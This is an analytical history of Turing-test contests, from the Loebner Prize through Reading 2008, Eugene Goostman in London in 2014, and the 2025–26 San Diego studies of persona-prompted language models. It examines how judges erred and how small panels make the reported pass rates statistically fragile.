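By 1996 the contest was much smaller. Salon's *Machine Language* (1997) was written by that year's only hidden human, who competed alongside five programs. Five judges, all men and one of them a founding editor of an AI journal, ranked the six parties from most to least human. She returned the next year as a judge. Loebner assured her that she needed no technical knowledge and that inexperience could even be a plus. The hidden human in 1997 was a woman who played pool with Loebner. Another judge, hoping to trip up the programs, asked every party whether it had learned to drive with a stick shift or an automatic. The Salon writer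 did not want to trick anyone, and she grew fond of a program called Barry.

The two approaches would probably lead to different levels of sensitivity even among judges with the same background. Describing a panel as "lay" or "expert" therefore leaves out how hard each judge tried to expose the programs.

In 2001 the contest moved to London's Science Museum. *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges* (de Aenlle, 2001) reported that the programs failed to fool the judges there. Two years later, in a letter to Salon, Loebner (2003) asked critics how his contest differed from Turing's exercise now that "the horrible rule" on topics was gone. One difference is that Turing's 1950 judge compares one human with one machine, while in the autumn 2003 contest nine judges scored each of ten parties separately, on a scale from "definitely a machine" to "definitely a human".

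The 2009 contest in Brighton, a year after the Reading final, had four judges: a psychologist, a linguist, a computer scientist and the host of a British technology programme. Each judge spoke to a human and a program, one after the other, for five minutes each, and had ten minutes to decide which was the human. The program with the most votes won, and the judges' rankings were used partly to break ties.

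In 2010 Suzette, a chatbot by the programmer Bruce Wilcox, fooled one judge, but a single vote is weak evidence. On a panel of four, such as Brighton's, one wrong verdict is 25 per cent and two are 50 per cent, so one judge's vote can move a program from below the 30 per cent mark to far above it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for one error in four runs from about 5 to 70 per cent.

For the last contest, in 2019, the organisers removed the judging panel and the hidden humans. Members of the public talked to the chatbots and voted for the ones they thought best. The voters knew they were talking only to machines, so no vote could be right or wrong.

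| Year | Judges | Hidden parties | What each judge provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Ten members of the public | 2 humans, 6 programs | A ranking with a dividing line |
| 1996 | Five, including an AI journal editor | 1 human, 5 programs | A ranking from 1 to 6 |
| 2003 | Nine | 2 humans, 8 programs | A separate score for each party |
| 2009 | Three academics or scientists and a presenter | Humans and programs in pairs | A choice within each pair, and a ranking |
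| 2019 | Visitors | Programs only | Votes |

### What the hidden humans did to seem human

The contest also gave a prize to the hidden human whom judges found most convincing. Charles Platt, a journalist and science-fiction writer, won it in 1994 by being, in his own words, "moody, irritable, and obnoxious". Christian, who quotes him, points out that a program can easily do the same. In 1989 an Irish student, Mark Humphrys, put online a program called MGonz that answered with insults whenever it had no other reply, and a stranger argued with it for almost an hour and a half. A program with no memory of the conversation can keep up an exchange of insults because each remark needs to respond only to the one before. Platt's manner may have helped judges distinguish him from the programs of 1994, but it would have been much less useful against a program like MGonz.

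Christian entered the 2009 contest as a hidden human. The organisers told him to be himself, but he ignored them and spent months preparing. In Smithsonian's *Man or Computer?* he explains that he filled his replies with personal details and paid as much attention to style as to content. No judge took him for a computer, and he won the award for the most human human.

Clay, by contrast, saw the 1991 contest as a chance to talk about Shakespeare for three hours. Judges kept asking what her favourite play was, and she gave a different answer each time to amuse herself, which confused some onlookers.

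The programs' scores depend on how hard the humans try, especially when judges compare the two directly. If a judge's d′ between a program and an unprepared human is 1, the program should win about 24 per cent of its comparisons. If the human prepares as Christian did and d′ rises to 2, the same program should win about 8 per cent. Someone who saw only the win rates would conclude that the program had become much worse.

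### Ninety-nine readers re-judge the 2003 contest

In 2003 the judges gave the two hidden humans average scores of 3.87 (the woman) and 3.67 (the man), both below 4, the score for "probably a human". Both still finished ahead of the best program, Jabberwock, though one judge gave Jabberwock a 4 and the man a 1, the score for "definitely a machine".

In *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction* (2005), Shah and Henry tested whether the judges were at fault or the humans really sounded like machines. They chose four conversations in which the 2003 judge had been wrong and gave the transcripts to 46 children aged 8 to 12 and 53 adults, all first-year undergraduates at a computer science school. Each person read one conversation and said whether each of the two speakers, including the original judge, was a human or a machine.

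| Conversation | Score from the 2003 judge | Readers who called the hidden party a machine | Readers who called the judge a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 2 and the man | Probably a machine | 19 of 31 | 14 of 31 |
| Judge 4 and the man | Definitely a machine | 4 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| Judge 7 and the woman | Definitely a machine | 10 of 19 | 11 of 19 |
| Judge 4 and Jabberwock | Probably a human | 21 of 24 | At most 5 of 24 |

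Almost no readers agreed with either of Judge 4's verdicts, and three-quarters of those who read the judge's conversation with the man decided that the judge was the machine. Shah and Henry conclude that both hidden humans sometimes seemed machine-like, and suggest that boredom or tiredness may make people in these contests write in a stilted way.

The totals suggest another explanation. Both speakers were human in the first three conversations, yet the 75 readers gave 77 "machine" verdicts, almost exactly one each. Most of them seem to have assumed that each conversation had one human and one machine, and to have picked the less human-sounding speaker as the machine. Readers who did this were bound to call one human a machine, however natural both sounded. This would explain the near-even splits for Judges 2 and 7, which are roughly what guessing would produce, and why Judge 4 seemed like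 a machine next to a person but like a person next to Jabberwock.

Shah and Henry may have encouraged this assumption. Before handing out the transcripts, the researcher talked to the readers about the film *I, Robot*. The paper's account of the procedure does not mention telling them that both speakers might be human.

Some of the readers' reasons resemble those given for judging Clay a machine. One child wrote of the man, "I think P1 is a machine because he knows a lot". The woman had asked Judge 7 "Hello. Who are you?" twice in under a minute, and when the judge asked about her areas of confidence, she answered only "Words".

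All twelve children who read the Jabberwock conversation identified the program, compared with nine of the twelve undergraduates. The groups are too small to show that the children were better, but the result gives no sign that a few months of computer science helped. Shah and Henry picked the four conversations out of ninety because judges had made errors in them, so this sample cannot show how often judges were wrong in 2003.

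### What a comparable series would have needed

If judges called programs human less often than in the previous year, the programs might have been worse, or the judges might have been better informed, more suspicious or freer to ask awkward questions. The hidden humans might also have tried harder. When the organisers changed several of these conditions at once, as in 1995, the results cannot separate their effects. Results from some years cannot be put on the same scale. For example, a rank of second out of six in 1996 has no equivalent score in 2003, because the rank depends on the other five parties.

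The contest would have needed a fixed format and conversation length to make its results comparable from year to year. It would also have needed to draw its judges and hidden humans from the same population each year and give them the same instructions. Publishing the verdicts on humans beside those on machines would have helped readers distinguish a change in the judges' suspicion from a change in the programs.

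It would also have needed far more judges. In 1991, five of ten judges called Weintraub's program human, a result with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 24 to 76 per cent. An organiser would need about 290 independent verdicts on a program in each of two years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent in how often judges call it human. No Loebner panel described here had more than ten judges.

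Even with small panels, the organisers could have looked for changes in the judges or rules by entering the same unchanged program every year. If judges began to identify it as a program more often, the judges or the rules must have changed. PC Therapist, which won four of the first five contests, came closest to being such a program, but Weintraub entered it under different topics and kept adding to it.

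## Reading, 2008: specialist judges and their errors

Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah ran the Loebner Prize final at the University of Reading in October 2008. It had 24 judges, more than twice as many as the Boston contest of 1991. The judges included the philosopher Luciano Floridi and two of his students. In *Turing's Imitation Game* (Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli, 2009), the three wrote that one or two questions had usually been enough to expose a program. Shah and Warwick, who knew which interlocutors were programs, replied in *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests* (2010) that the three judges had been right less than 56 per cent of the time and had not noticed their mistakes.

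### Three kinds of pair

Since 2004, Loebner's judges had questioned a human and a program side by side for more than twenty minutes. Warwick and Shah thought the programs were not ready for this, so they cut the time to the five minutes in Turing's forecast (Shah, 2009, *2008 Loebner Prize*). They also wanted a wider range of judges. More than a hundred people aged 8 to 64, experts and laypeople, took part in a preliminary round with thirteen programs and chose six for the final. The judges in the final included journalists, philosophers, computer scientists and local people.

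Each judge sat at a split screen, typed to two hidden parties at once and then classified each of them. Each judge tested four pairs, for a total of 96 tests. Most pairs had one human and one program, but some had two humans or two programs. Warwick and Shah (2016) write in *The 2008 Reading University Turing Tests* that they added these control pairs without telling the judges, to catch anyone who automatically answered "one of each".

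There were 24 pairs of humans. Shah's doctoral thesis, *Deception-detection and machine intelligence in practical Turing tests* (2010), counts 60 tests with one human and one program, which leaves 12 with two programs. Those 12 replaced the tests of the sixth finalist, Alice. IOL, a South African news site, reported that Alice had dropped out because it could not be set up in time.

### Three judges out of twelve

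Each of the five remaining programs met 12 judges alongside a human. Elbot, by Fred Roberts, convinced three of them that it was human and won the bronze medal. Convincing a fourth would have taken it past the 30 per cent mark. The organisers said that two of the programs had come "very close to passing", according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Program Texts Its Way to Turing Test Award*.

Elbot fooled three of the 12 judges, or 25 per cent, but with so few judges its long-run rate could have been anywhere from roughly 9 to 53 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). A program that fooled 30 per cent of judges in the long run would fool three or fewer out of 12 about half the time.

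The result does not even establish that Elbot was the most convincing of the five programs. According to Shah, programs deceived judges in 8.33 per cent of the 60 mixed tests, or five tests. If all five programs had been equally good, each fooling one judge in 12 in the long run, there would have been a 31 per cent chance that at least one would fool three or more judges.

Press reports made the programs look slightly better than this. Strickland (2008), in *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short*, wrote that every program fooled at least one judge. Since Elbot fooled three, that would require at least seven deceptions in total.

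One hidden human, a woman whose first language was not English, also had a large effect on the results. In *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence* (Shah, 2008) and the comments beneath it, Shah explains that the runner-up, Eugene Goostman, fooled a journalist from *The Times*, who took the woman for the machine. Elbot also fooled a judge when paired with her, so she was the human in two of the five deceptions. A judge who compared her with a third program, Ultra Hal, identified both correctly.

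### Two rules for a good question

Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli gave the programs a score of zero. They attributed the programs' few successes to judges who had asked useless questions. They saw no reason to leave such a test to the untrained "man in the street", even though Turing had suggested it, and argued that nobody would let untrained people test a nuclear power station.

Their first rule was that a question should draw out as much information as possible, as in the game of twenty questions. Some judges at Reading had asked "are you a computer?" or "do you believe in God?", and neither a yes nor a no would help them decide. In the University of Reading's *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008), for example, a judge asked Jabberwacky, one of the five programs, whether it was a robot, and it replied that it was human.

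The second rule was to ask a question that a respondent could answer only by understanding it. "What do you do for a living?" fails because a program can have a reply ready. Floridi asked instead whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. The human, who turned out to be Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, pointed out that the test did not allow hand-holding. Jabberwacky replied, "We live in eternity. So, yeah, no. We don't believe." Floridi also asked it what was wrong with the sentence "The four capitals of the UK are three, Manchester and Liverpool", and it answered that the fourth Gospel was the best. The three judges also asked how the colour red smells, and whether Oxford is north of London if London is south of Oxford.

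Both rules depend on how much more likely one kind of party is to give an answer than the other. Humans and programs are about equally likely to deny being a robot, so a denial gives the judge almost no evidence. The question about Oxford also calls for a yes or a no, but it is more useful. A program that guesses will get it right half the time, so a human is only about twice as likely to give the right answer, but a wrong answer points strongly to a program.

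A question also works better if the programmer has not prepared for it. Shah describes a program in the preliminary round that invited people to ask whether an orange or the moon was larger. One judge asked about a house and a mouse instead, and the program answered incorrectly.

### The organisers check the verdicts

Floridi and his students took part in nine of the 96 tests. Shah and Warwick concluded that the group had mistaken a program for a human, or a human for a program, several times, and that the group's article treated some of these wrong verdicts as correct. Shah and Warwick blamed the judges' style of questioning, which they called "power over solidarity", meaning roughly that the judges cross-examined the hidden parties instead of chatting with them as equals.

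Their figure of less than 56 per cent could mean that the three judges identified both hidden parties correctly in five of nine tests, or that they identified ten of the 18 hidden parties correctly. Both come to 55.6 per cent. In the first case the judges did much better than chance, since guessing among the four possible combinations would be right 25 per cent of the time. In the second they did hardly any better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

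The transcripts also reveal a mistake in the judges' article. Floridi and his students wrote that Jabberwacky had failed badly when asked how many CDs would fit in a jewellery box. In the conversation that matches their account, the judge put that question only to the human. The judge asked Jabberwacky about hanging a painting, and it answered, "If I could, I wouldn't." The mistake suggests that the three judges remembered their tests as neater than they were, though it doesn't make Jabberwacky any more convincing.

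The judges may have had little reason to doubt themselves. They mention finding out who or what they had been talking to in only two cases, Floridi's conversation with Hodges and a pair that Turilli had correctly judged to be two programs. If nobody told them whether their other verdicts were right, they would have heard only about their successes.

A judge from the preliminary round was just as confident. Commenting on Shah's announcement, he wrote that none of the programs could have fooled him and that the judges in the final "must have been idiots". He had told each program that his car was red and then asked what colour it was, and most could not answer. But every hidden party in the preliminary round was a program, so he had no chance to mistake a human for a program.

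### Expecting one of each

Floridi and his students say they found out that a pair might contain two programs only because Turilli became convinced he was talking to two. They called this possibility a confusing departure from Turing's test. A judge who knew the usual format would have expected one human and one program in each pair.

This expectation alone could have caused many errors. A judge who always spotted the program in a mixed pair, but assumed every pair was mixed, would call one party human and the other a machine each time, and would therefore misjudge one party in every pair of two humans or two programs.

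| Pair | Tests | Tests with both parties right | Parties right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human, one program | 60 | 60 | 120 of 120 |
| Two humans | 24 | 0 | 24 of 48 |
| Two programs | 12 | 0 | 12 of 24 |
| All | 96 | 60 (62.5%) | 156 of 192 (81%) |

This judge would get both parties right in between five and six of nine typical tests. So if Shah and Warwick were counting tests, the false expectation alone would produce about the same score as the three judges'. The imaginary judge would also make both kinds of error, calling one human a machine in each pair of humans and one program human in each pair of programs. If Shah and Warwick were counting parties, this judge would get 14 or 15 right out of 18, and a score of ten would need further explanation.

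The expectation only partly excuses the three judges, however. If their questions had worked as well as they believed, two humans giving sensible answers should have been as easy to notice as the two programs that Turilli caught.

Another judge's verdict shows how hard these errors are to interpret. Shah and Warwick's *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue* includes a test in which a man from Reading questioned two humans, neither a native English speaker. He called one, an international student, a machine that had "missed some questions". The student had often returned the judge's questions instead of answering them. The judge may have found the student unconvincing, or he may have assumed that one of the two was a machine and tried to pick it out.

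Shah and Warwick justify the control pairs with Turing's 1952 proposal that jurors should sometimes meet a real man. But this possibility makes jurors more careful only if they know about it. The controls at Reading were hidden, so they could mislead a careful judge who trusted the usual format as well as catch a careless one.

### What nine tests can settle

Nine tests are enough to cast serious doubt on the three judges' confidence. Someone who was right in 95 per cent of tests would make four or more mistakes in nine less than one time in a thousand. The main way to defend their claim is to suppose the mistakes came from the control pairs.

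Nine tests are too few to show that specialists are worse judges than laypeople. The 95 per cent confidence interval for five correct judgements out of nine is about 27 to 81 per cent. The organisers would have needed roughly 95 tests from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a group that is right 56 per cent of the time from one that is right 75 per cent of the time. They ran about that many tests in the whole final.

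Across the whole panel, programs deceived judges in 8 per cent of mixed tests. That figure is not comparable with the three judges' 56 per cent, because it leaves out the control pairs and every human whom a judge called a machine. A fair comparison would score the other 21 judges in the same way as these three.

Research on lie detection provides some evidence about specialists. Shah and Warwick cite findings that experienced police investigators are no better than laypeople at telling true statements from false ones, but are more likely to call a statement deceptive. In signal detection terms, the investigators have about the same sensitivity as laypeople but a different criterion. A stricter criterion for judging something human would not fully explain what happened to Floridi and his students, because a judge who was merely too suspicious would rarely take a program for a human.

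The specialist judges' knowledge of older programs may have given them false confidence. They recognised Jabberwacky's changes of subject as a trick from ELIZA. In *From the Buzzing in Turing's Head to Machine Intelligence Contests* (Shah and Warwick, 2010), the organisers note that Loebner judges had dismissed some programs as copies of ELIZA while ranking others as human. Knowing ELIZA's tricks helps a judge catch programs that use them, but is less useful against programs that work differently.

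The organisers had reasons to want their critics to be wrong. Before the final, Warwick called a pass at Reading "a real possibility", and Floridi and his students wrote afterwards that half a century of work had brought more or less zero progress. Shah publicly objected to that phrase and complained about academics who agreed to be judges just to show how poor the programs were. The 2010 conference paper also appealed for a sponsor. But Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel-paired imitation game*, reported plainly that no program had reached 30 per cent. Their count of the three judges' errors comes from recorded verdicts and is probably sound. Their explanation is weaker, because nine tests cannot show that a friendlier style would have worked better.

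The rules for questions do not depend on how well their authors scored, but they need another condition: humans must find the question easy. One judge asked both parties whether it would be rude to stick your tongue out at a mirror. The hidden human replied, "I do not understand that", and still could not answer two minutes later. If many humans also fail a question, a failed answer is only weak evidence that the respondent is a program, just as an irrelevant reply was when the hidden human was a paranoid patient.

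A program may also get past a single good question by luck. When a judge in the next round tried the handshake question on Jabberwacky, part of its reply was "Hard to say", which could pass for a joke. The judge asked what another part of the reply meant, and the program began talking about a second-best friend.

A question that breaks the second rule can still work if the judge follows it up. When the judge asked Jabberwacky what it did for a living, it replied that it made "sortware", a typing error that made it look more human. The judge then asked what sort of software, and it replied that a taco was not a soup. Floridi and his students considered linking questions in this way, but thought their first questions had made it unnecessary.

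## London, 2014: Eugene Goostman and the 30 per cent threshold

In June 2014 Kevin Warwick announced that Eugene Goostman, the runner-up at Reading in 2008, had become the first program to pass the Turing test. Vladimir Veselov and his team had written it to play a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. Warwick and Huma Shah ran the contest at the Royal Society in London, where ten of the 30 judges, or 33 per cent, failed to identify Eugene as a machine. This was just above the 30 per cent mark that the organisers took from Turing's forecast. But at most six of those ten judges called Eugene human, and the others said they were unsure.

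### One human and one machine in every pair

Eugene competed with four other programs, Elbot, JFred, Ultra Hal and Cleverbot. Each judge played five games, one with each program and each with a different hidden human, for 150 games in all. As at Reading, the judge typed to both parties side by side for five minutes and then marked each one as human, machine or unsure. This time there were no control pairs. The organisers told the judges that every pair had one human and one machine, and checked that they had understood.

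Warwick and Shah did not pay the hidden humans, and asked them to be themselves without revealing their identities. Judges could raise any topic as long as they were courteous.

The organisers' accounts disagree about what happened when the time ran out. According to their main report, the judges looked back over both conversations before deciding. But Warwick and Shah (2016) write in *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* that the screen cut off and the judges had to rely on first impressions. Bennie Mols, a science writer who was one of the judges, also recalls in *Communications of the ACM* that the screen went blank. If so, the judges could not reread an answer that had seemed odd.

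### Six, ten or thirteen judges out of 30

Warwick and Shah published the ten conversations in which judges failed to identify Eugene, along with each judge's verdicts on both parties. They also described three games in which the judge identified Eugene but not the human. Eugene's score depends on which of these games count.

| What counts as a success for Eugene | Games out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
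| The judge called Eugene human and the human a machine | 2 | 7% |
| The judge called Eugene human | 6 | 20% |
| The judge did not call Eugene a machine | 10 | 33% |
| The judge was wrong or unsure about either party | 13 | 43% |

The organisers prefer the figure of 33 per cent, which they call the stricter reading because it excludes mistakes about the human. It is generous in another way, because it counts judges who could not decide, and they had not taken the program for a person.

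The pass also depended on a single verdict. If the program had fooled nine of the 30 judges instead of ten, it would have scored exactly 30 per cent, and the threshold in the organisers' report was more than 30 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for ten out of 30 runs from about 19 to 51 per cent. A program that fools 25 per cent of judges in the long run would still fool ten or more out of 30 about one time in five.

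The verdicts on the humans allow a rough estimate of the judges' sensitivity. In Eugene's 30 games, judges called the human opponent human 23 times and a machine five times, and were unsure twice. If "unsure" counts as "machine", d′ is about 1.6 and c is 0.06. If it counts as "human", d′ is about 1.4 and c is −0.27. Counting the unsure verdicts as "human" raises Eugene's score from 20 to 33 per cent but only slightly lowers the estimate of how well the judges could tell it from a person. By this measure Eugene was easier to detect than Joseph Weintraub's program was in Boston in 1991, when d′ was about 1.0, although the Boston rules protected the programs from trick questions.

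### Judges who did not use what they knew

Each pair had exactly one human, so a judge who was sure about one party should have been sure about the other. Most of the ten judges did not reason this way. Four called both parties human, and two correctly identified the human but were unsure about Eugene. If those two had concluded that Eugene was the machine, its score would have fallen to eight out of 30, or 27 per cent.

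A forced choice would have prevented such verdicts. In the published marks, Eugene scored higher than the human in three games, lower in 20 and the same in seven. Counting each tie as half a win would give Eugene a win rate of about 22 per cent.

The "unsure" option even gave points to a program that had said nothing. Cleverbot scored 7 per cent because two of the 30 judges marked it "unsure", although none called it human. In one of those two games, a technical fault stopped it from replying. The judge typed "silence is golden" and "you make great conversation", then chose "unsure". Warwick and Shah (2015) accept in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* that a machine could pass their test by staying silent. Joseph Weizenbaum had made much the same point forty years earlier in his parody of PARRY.

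### The boy from Odessa

One of the judges who took Eugene for a human was an actress and writer. When she asked what it had eaten for breakfast, it refused to answer "such a provocative question" and asked about her work. She told it, and it offered to read her books "if they ain't too tedious". She called this rude, and it told her to calm down. It mentioned Odessa only in its last message, when she asked where it was from.

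The hidden human in that game was a woman who said her most painful memory was doing badly in her GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. The judge asked whether that was really the worst thing that had happened to her, and marked her as definitely a machine. Warwick and Shah found nothing wrong with the woman's answers but thought them a little dull compared with Eugene's.

Another judge, an expert on machines and robotics, asked both parties for their height, weight, gender and age. The hidden man typed only 18 words in the whole conversation, while Eugene typed more than 100. Eugene gave its height but not its weight, saying its grandfather had taught it not to disclose such things. It also said it was 13 and asked what the judge did for a living. According to the main report, the expert decided that both parties were human.

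The organisers considered this quite an achievement for Eugene. But the expert asked the kind of questions that Luciano Floridi and his students had warned against at Reading, because a programmer can prepare answers to them. The expert's knowledge of machines was little help because it did not guide the choice of questions. Warwick and Shah also write that the expert eventually gave in and responded to Eugene's questions, but the transcript they printed contains no such response.

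The expert may not have been fooled. *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, a later account by Warwick and Shah, says that this judge was unsure about both parties. That would leave five of the 30 judges, or 17 per cent, who called Eugene human. The same account changes the 43 per cent figure to 45 per cent, which is impossible with 30 judges.

Eugene's persona gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge, as paranoia had done for PARRY. But the organisers point out that Eugene often did not reveal this persona. In the ten published conversations, it gave its age once and named Odessa twice. Four of the six judges who reportedly called it human thought it was a non-native speaker of English, but only two thought it was a teenager. One took it for an adult native speaker. The persona probably persuaded judges more through Eugene's odd English than through its stated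 age.

Warwick and Shah also credit Eugene's habit of answering a question with another question, which let it steer the conversation. In four of the ten conversations, it said it had forgotten to ask where the judge was from. Each judge met Eugene only once, so none could notice the repetition. The tactic may well have helped, but the organisers published only Eugene's successes. If Eugene used the same lines just as often in the other 20 games, those lines cannot explain why it fooled only some judges.

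### A joke about left hands

Some of the humans gave answers that counted against them. One judge asked a woman how many left hands she had, and she replied, "The same as right hands, and how about you?" The judge marked her as a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for human-like conversation. Warwick and Shah attribute the mistake to her joke, and say they had already noticed that judges tend to associate humour with machines.

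The joke may not have been the reason. In a game against JFred, the same judge gave another hidden human 20 out of 100 and took JFred for a man who was probably American. The hidden human had made no jokes, but had twice claimed not to know their own name. Humour can also help. In the organisers' 2012 contest, a judge correctly identified a hidden human who claimed to be the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo.

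### Bletchley Park, 2012: one hidden party or two

The 2012 contest took place at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a codebreaker, on the hundredth anniversary of his birth. It had 30 judges, 25 hidden humans and the same five programs as in London. In *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, Shah, Warwick and colleagues used the contest to compare the two-party and three-party tests directly, with five minutes for each.

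| | Two-party test | Three-party test |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with one machine | 30 | 60 |
| Judge called the machine human | 5 (17%) | 8 (13%) |
| Judge was unsure about the machine | 2 | 0 |
| Machine not identified | 7 (23%) | 8 (13%) |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the three-party test was almost twice as hard for the machines. But most of the gap comes from the two unsure verdicts, and without them the figures are 17 per cent and 13 per cent. Even the larger gap is weak evidence, because chance would produce a difference that large nearly a quarter of the time if the two formats were equally hard.

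Judges in the three-party tests also had to divide their five minutes between two conversations. One judge exchanged seven messages with a machine and only three with the human beside it, then called both human. Shah and colleagues suggest that a judge who finds one conversation more interesting may neglect the other, and they ask whether three-party tests should last twice as long. Until someone tries that, the comparison can't separate the effect of adding a second party from the effect of having less time for each conversation.

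### Humans who did not know the right things

Kevin Warwick took part at Bletchley Park as a hidden human, and none of his six judges called him human. Warwick and Shah include one of the conversations in *Intelligent Agents*. The judge typed "I'm good", and Warwick asked whether that was the judge's name, as in *The Good Life*, a British television comedy about a couple, Tom and Barbara Good. The judge had apparently never heard of the programme and decided that Warwick was definitely a machine.

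Warwick was an unusual hidden human because he was one of the organisers and knew what machines tended to say. The organisers had asked the hidden humans not to help the programs by seeming machine-like. His six failures are therefore weak evidence of how often judges would misjudge an ordinary person.

Other judges tested general knowledge. One opened with the word "pastasciutta", an Italian term for pasta dishes, and asked if anything about it was familiar. The hidden human did not recognise it, and the judge decided the human was a machine. In another conversation, a teenage judge made the same mistake about a man who kept mentioning bands and films, including *Ghost in the Shell*, which the judge did not seem to know.

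Warwick and Shah (2014) describe these as "prejudiced assumptions" about what everybody should know. They argue that some judges accept another party as an intelligent human only if it thinks as the judges do and knows what they know. The judges who took Cynthia Clay for a machine in 1991 made the opposite assumption, that no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Many English speakers have never heard of pastasciutta, and a programmer could easily add the word to a program's database, so the question did little to separate people from programs.

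### The objections of 2014

Warwick expected some people to say that other programs had already passed the Turing test. He answered in his announcement that this contest had independent verification, unrestricted conversations and more simultaneous comparisons than any before it. *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2014) quotes the announcement.

AI researchers objected mainly to the standard. In *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News*, Aaronson pointed out that Turing's figure was a prediction, not a pass mark. He thought the sample conversation in Turing's paper was more important to look at. In it, a witness discusses whether Mr Pickwick would mind being compared to a winter's day. Nothing in Eugene's published conversations comes close to that level.

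Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, agreed about the 30 per cent figure. In Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, he instead favoured the standard set by Turing's game between a man and a woman, as Copeland does. The London contest did not include that game, so it lacked this baseline. Shanahan also thought that five minutes was too short to show human-level AI and that the 13-year-old persona bent the rules. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set a much higher standard in *Turing Testing and the Game of Life* (2014), arguing that the real task was to build a system that could do everything a person with a mind can do, over a lifetime.

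Warwick and Shah replied that they had followed Turing's words rather than what others wished he had written. They could find no figures in his work to use as rules apart from the 1950 forecast. They also denied that the test was ever a measure of human-level intelligence. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the five-minute limit, but it does not justify treating the forecast as a pass mark. They also concede much of Shanahan's point, since a pass on these terms shows only that a program can hold a short conversation well enough to convince some judges that it is human.

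When critics complained that cleverer judges would have exposed the programs, the organisers replied that Turing had wanted average, non-expert judges. Warwick and Shah accept that a jury of 12 computer scientists or other experts would probably not have let any program reach 30 per cent. They add that the two most accurate judges at Bletchley Park were not experts, and that one was a young teenager. But each judge there had only six rounds, so luck could easily have decided who scored highest.

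The London panel was not average either. NeuroBanter's *The importance of being Eugene* (2014) names the politician Lord Sharkey and the actor Robert Llewellyn among the judges. The panel also had a Fellow of the Royal Society and three professors, and Warwick and Shah admit that these were "not really the 'average interrogators'" whom Turing had imagined. Mols had published a book about the Turing test two years earlier. He caught one program by asking for its opinions and memories, and by noticing that it produced a long answer faster than a human could type. A less experienced panel might have been easier to fool, but the organisers did not report separate results for experts and laypeople. They planned to show the transcripts to new judges, partly to find out whether some groups are easier to deceive.

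## San Diego, 2025 and 2026: the same models with and without a persona

Eugene Goostman always played a boy from Odessa in the London contest, so the results could not show how much the persona helped. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, tested large language models with and without a persona. In some games they gave the model a character to play, and in others they told it only to convince the judge that it was human. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with the character and 36 per cent without it.

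The first results appeared in a preprint in March 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a replication that gave participants three times as long to talk.

### Six machines and two groups of judges

The participants in the first study were 126 psychology undergraduates, who took part for course credit. The second study used 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played four rounds as a judge and four as a hidden human. Each three-party game lasted up to five minutes, and the judge had to pick one party as the human. Across 1,023 games, the typical conversation had eight messages, so the judge asked each party about four questions.

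Jones and Bergen divided six machines into four groups and planned for each judge to meet one machine from each group, chosen at random where a group had two. Every judge would therefore meet models both with and without a persona, so differences between judges cannot explain the persona's effect. The researchers also registered their hypotheses in advance, including the prediction that judges would be unable to tell the models with a persona from people.

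A win rate near 50 per cent can mean that a machine imitates people well or that the judges are not trying. To tell which, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, the 1960s program. Judges picked it as the human in 23 per cent of its games, so they could tell some machines from people, though far from perfectly.

| Machine | Win rate with students | Win rate with online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) |
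| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) |

If every attentive judge had recognized ELIZA as the machine and the rest had guessed, nearly half the judges would have been guessing. That figure is an upper limit, because some judges chose ELIZA as the human on the grounds that it behaved so unlike a modern chatbot (one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude") and were not guessing.

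Guessing pulls every win rate towards 50 per cent but not past it. Careless judging might therefore explain part of the 56 per cent win rate of Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona, but not GPT-4.5's 73 per cent. The judges' d′, a measure of how well they told the model from the human, was about 0.5 for GPT-4.5 without the persona and about −0.9 with it. They still detected a difference, but the persona led them to usually take the model for the human.

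### What the persona prompt changed

The persona was a 19-year-old, a bit nerdy and introverted, who liked video games and internet culture and used slang. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) reprints part of the prompt, which also instructed the model not to try very hard to convince anyone. The prompt without a persona instead gave the model the goal of convincing the judge it was human. Both prompts included the rules of the game, details of the interface and recent news.

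The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 28 to 47 points. It raised LLaMa's from 38 to 56 per cent, a gain of 18 points with an interval of about 7 to 29. These figures measure the effect of the whole prompt, so they cannot show whether slang, youth, introversion or the advice not to try raised the win rates. Jones and Bergen call for experiments to separate these features.

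They had picked this persona because it did best in a pilot study with five prompts and seven models. The main experiments used new games, so choosing the best prompt beforehand did not inflate the win rates, but another persona might well have done worse.

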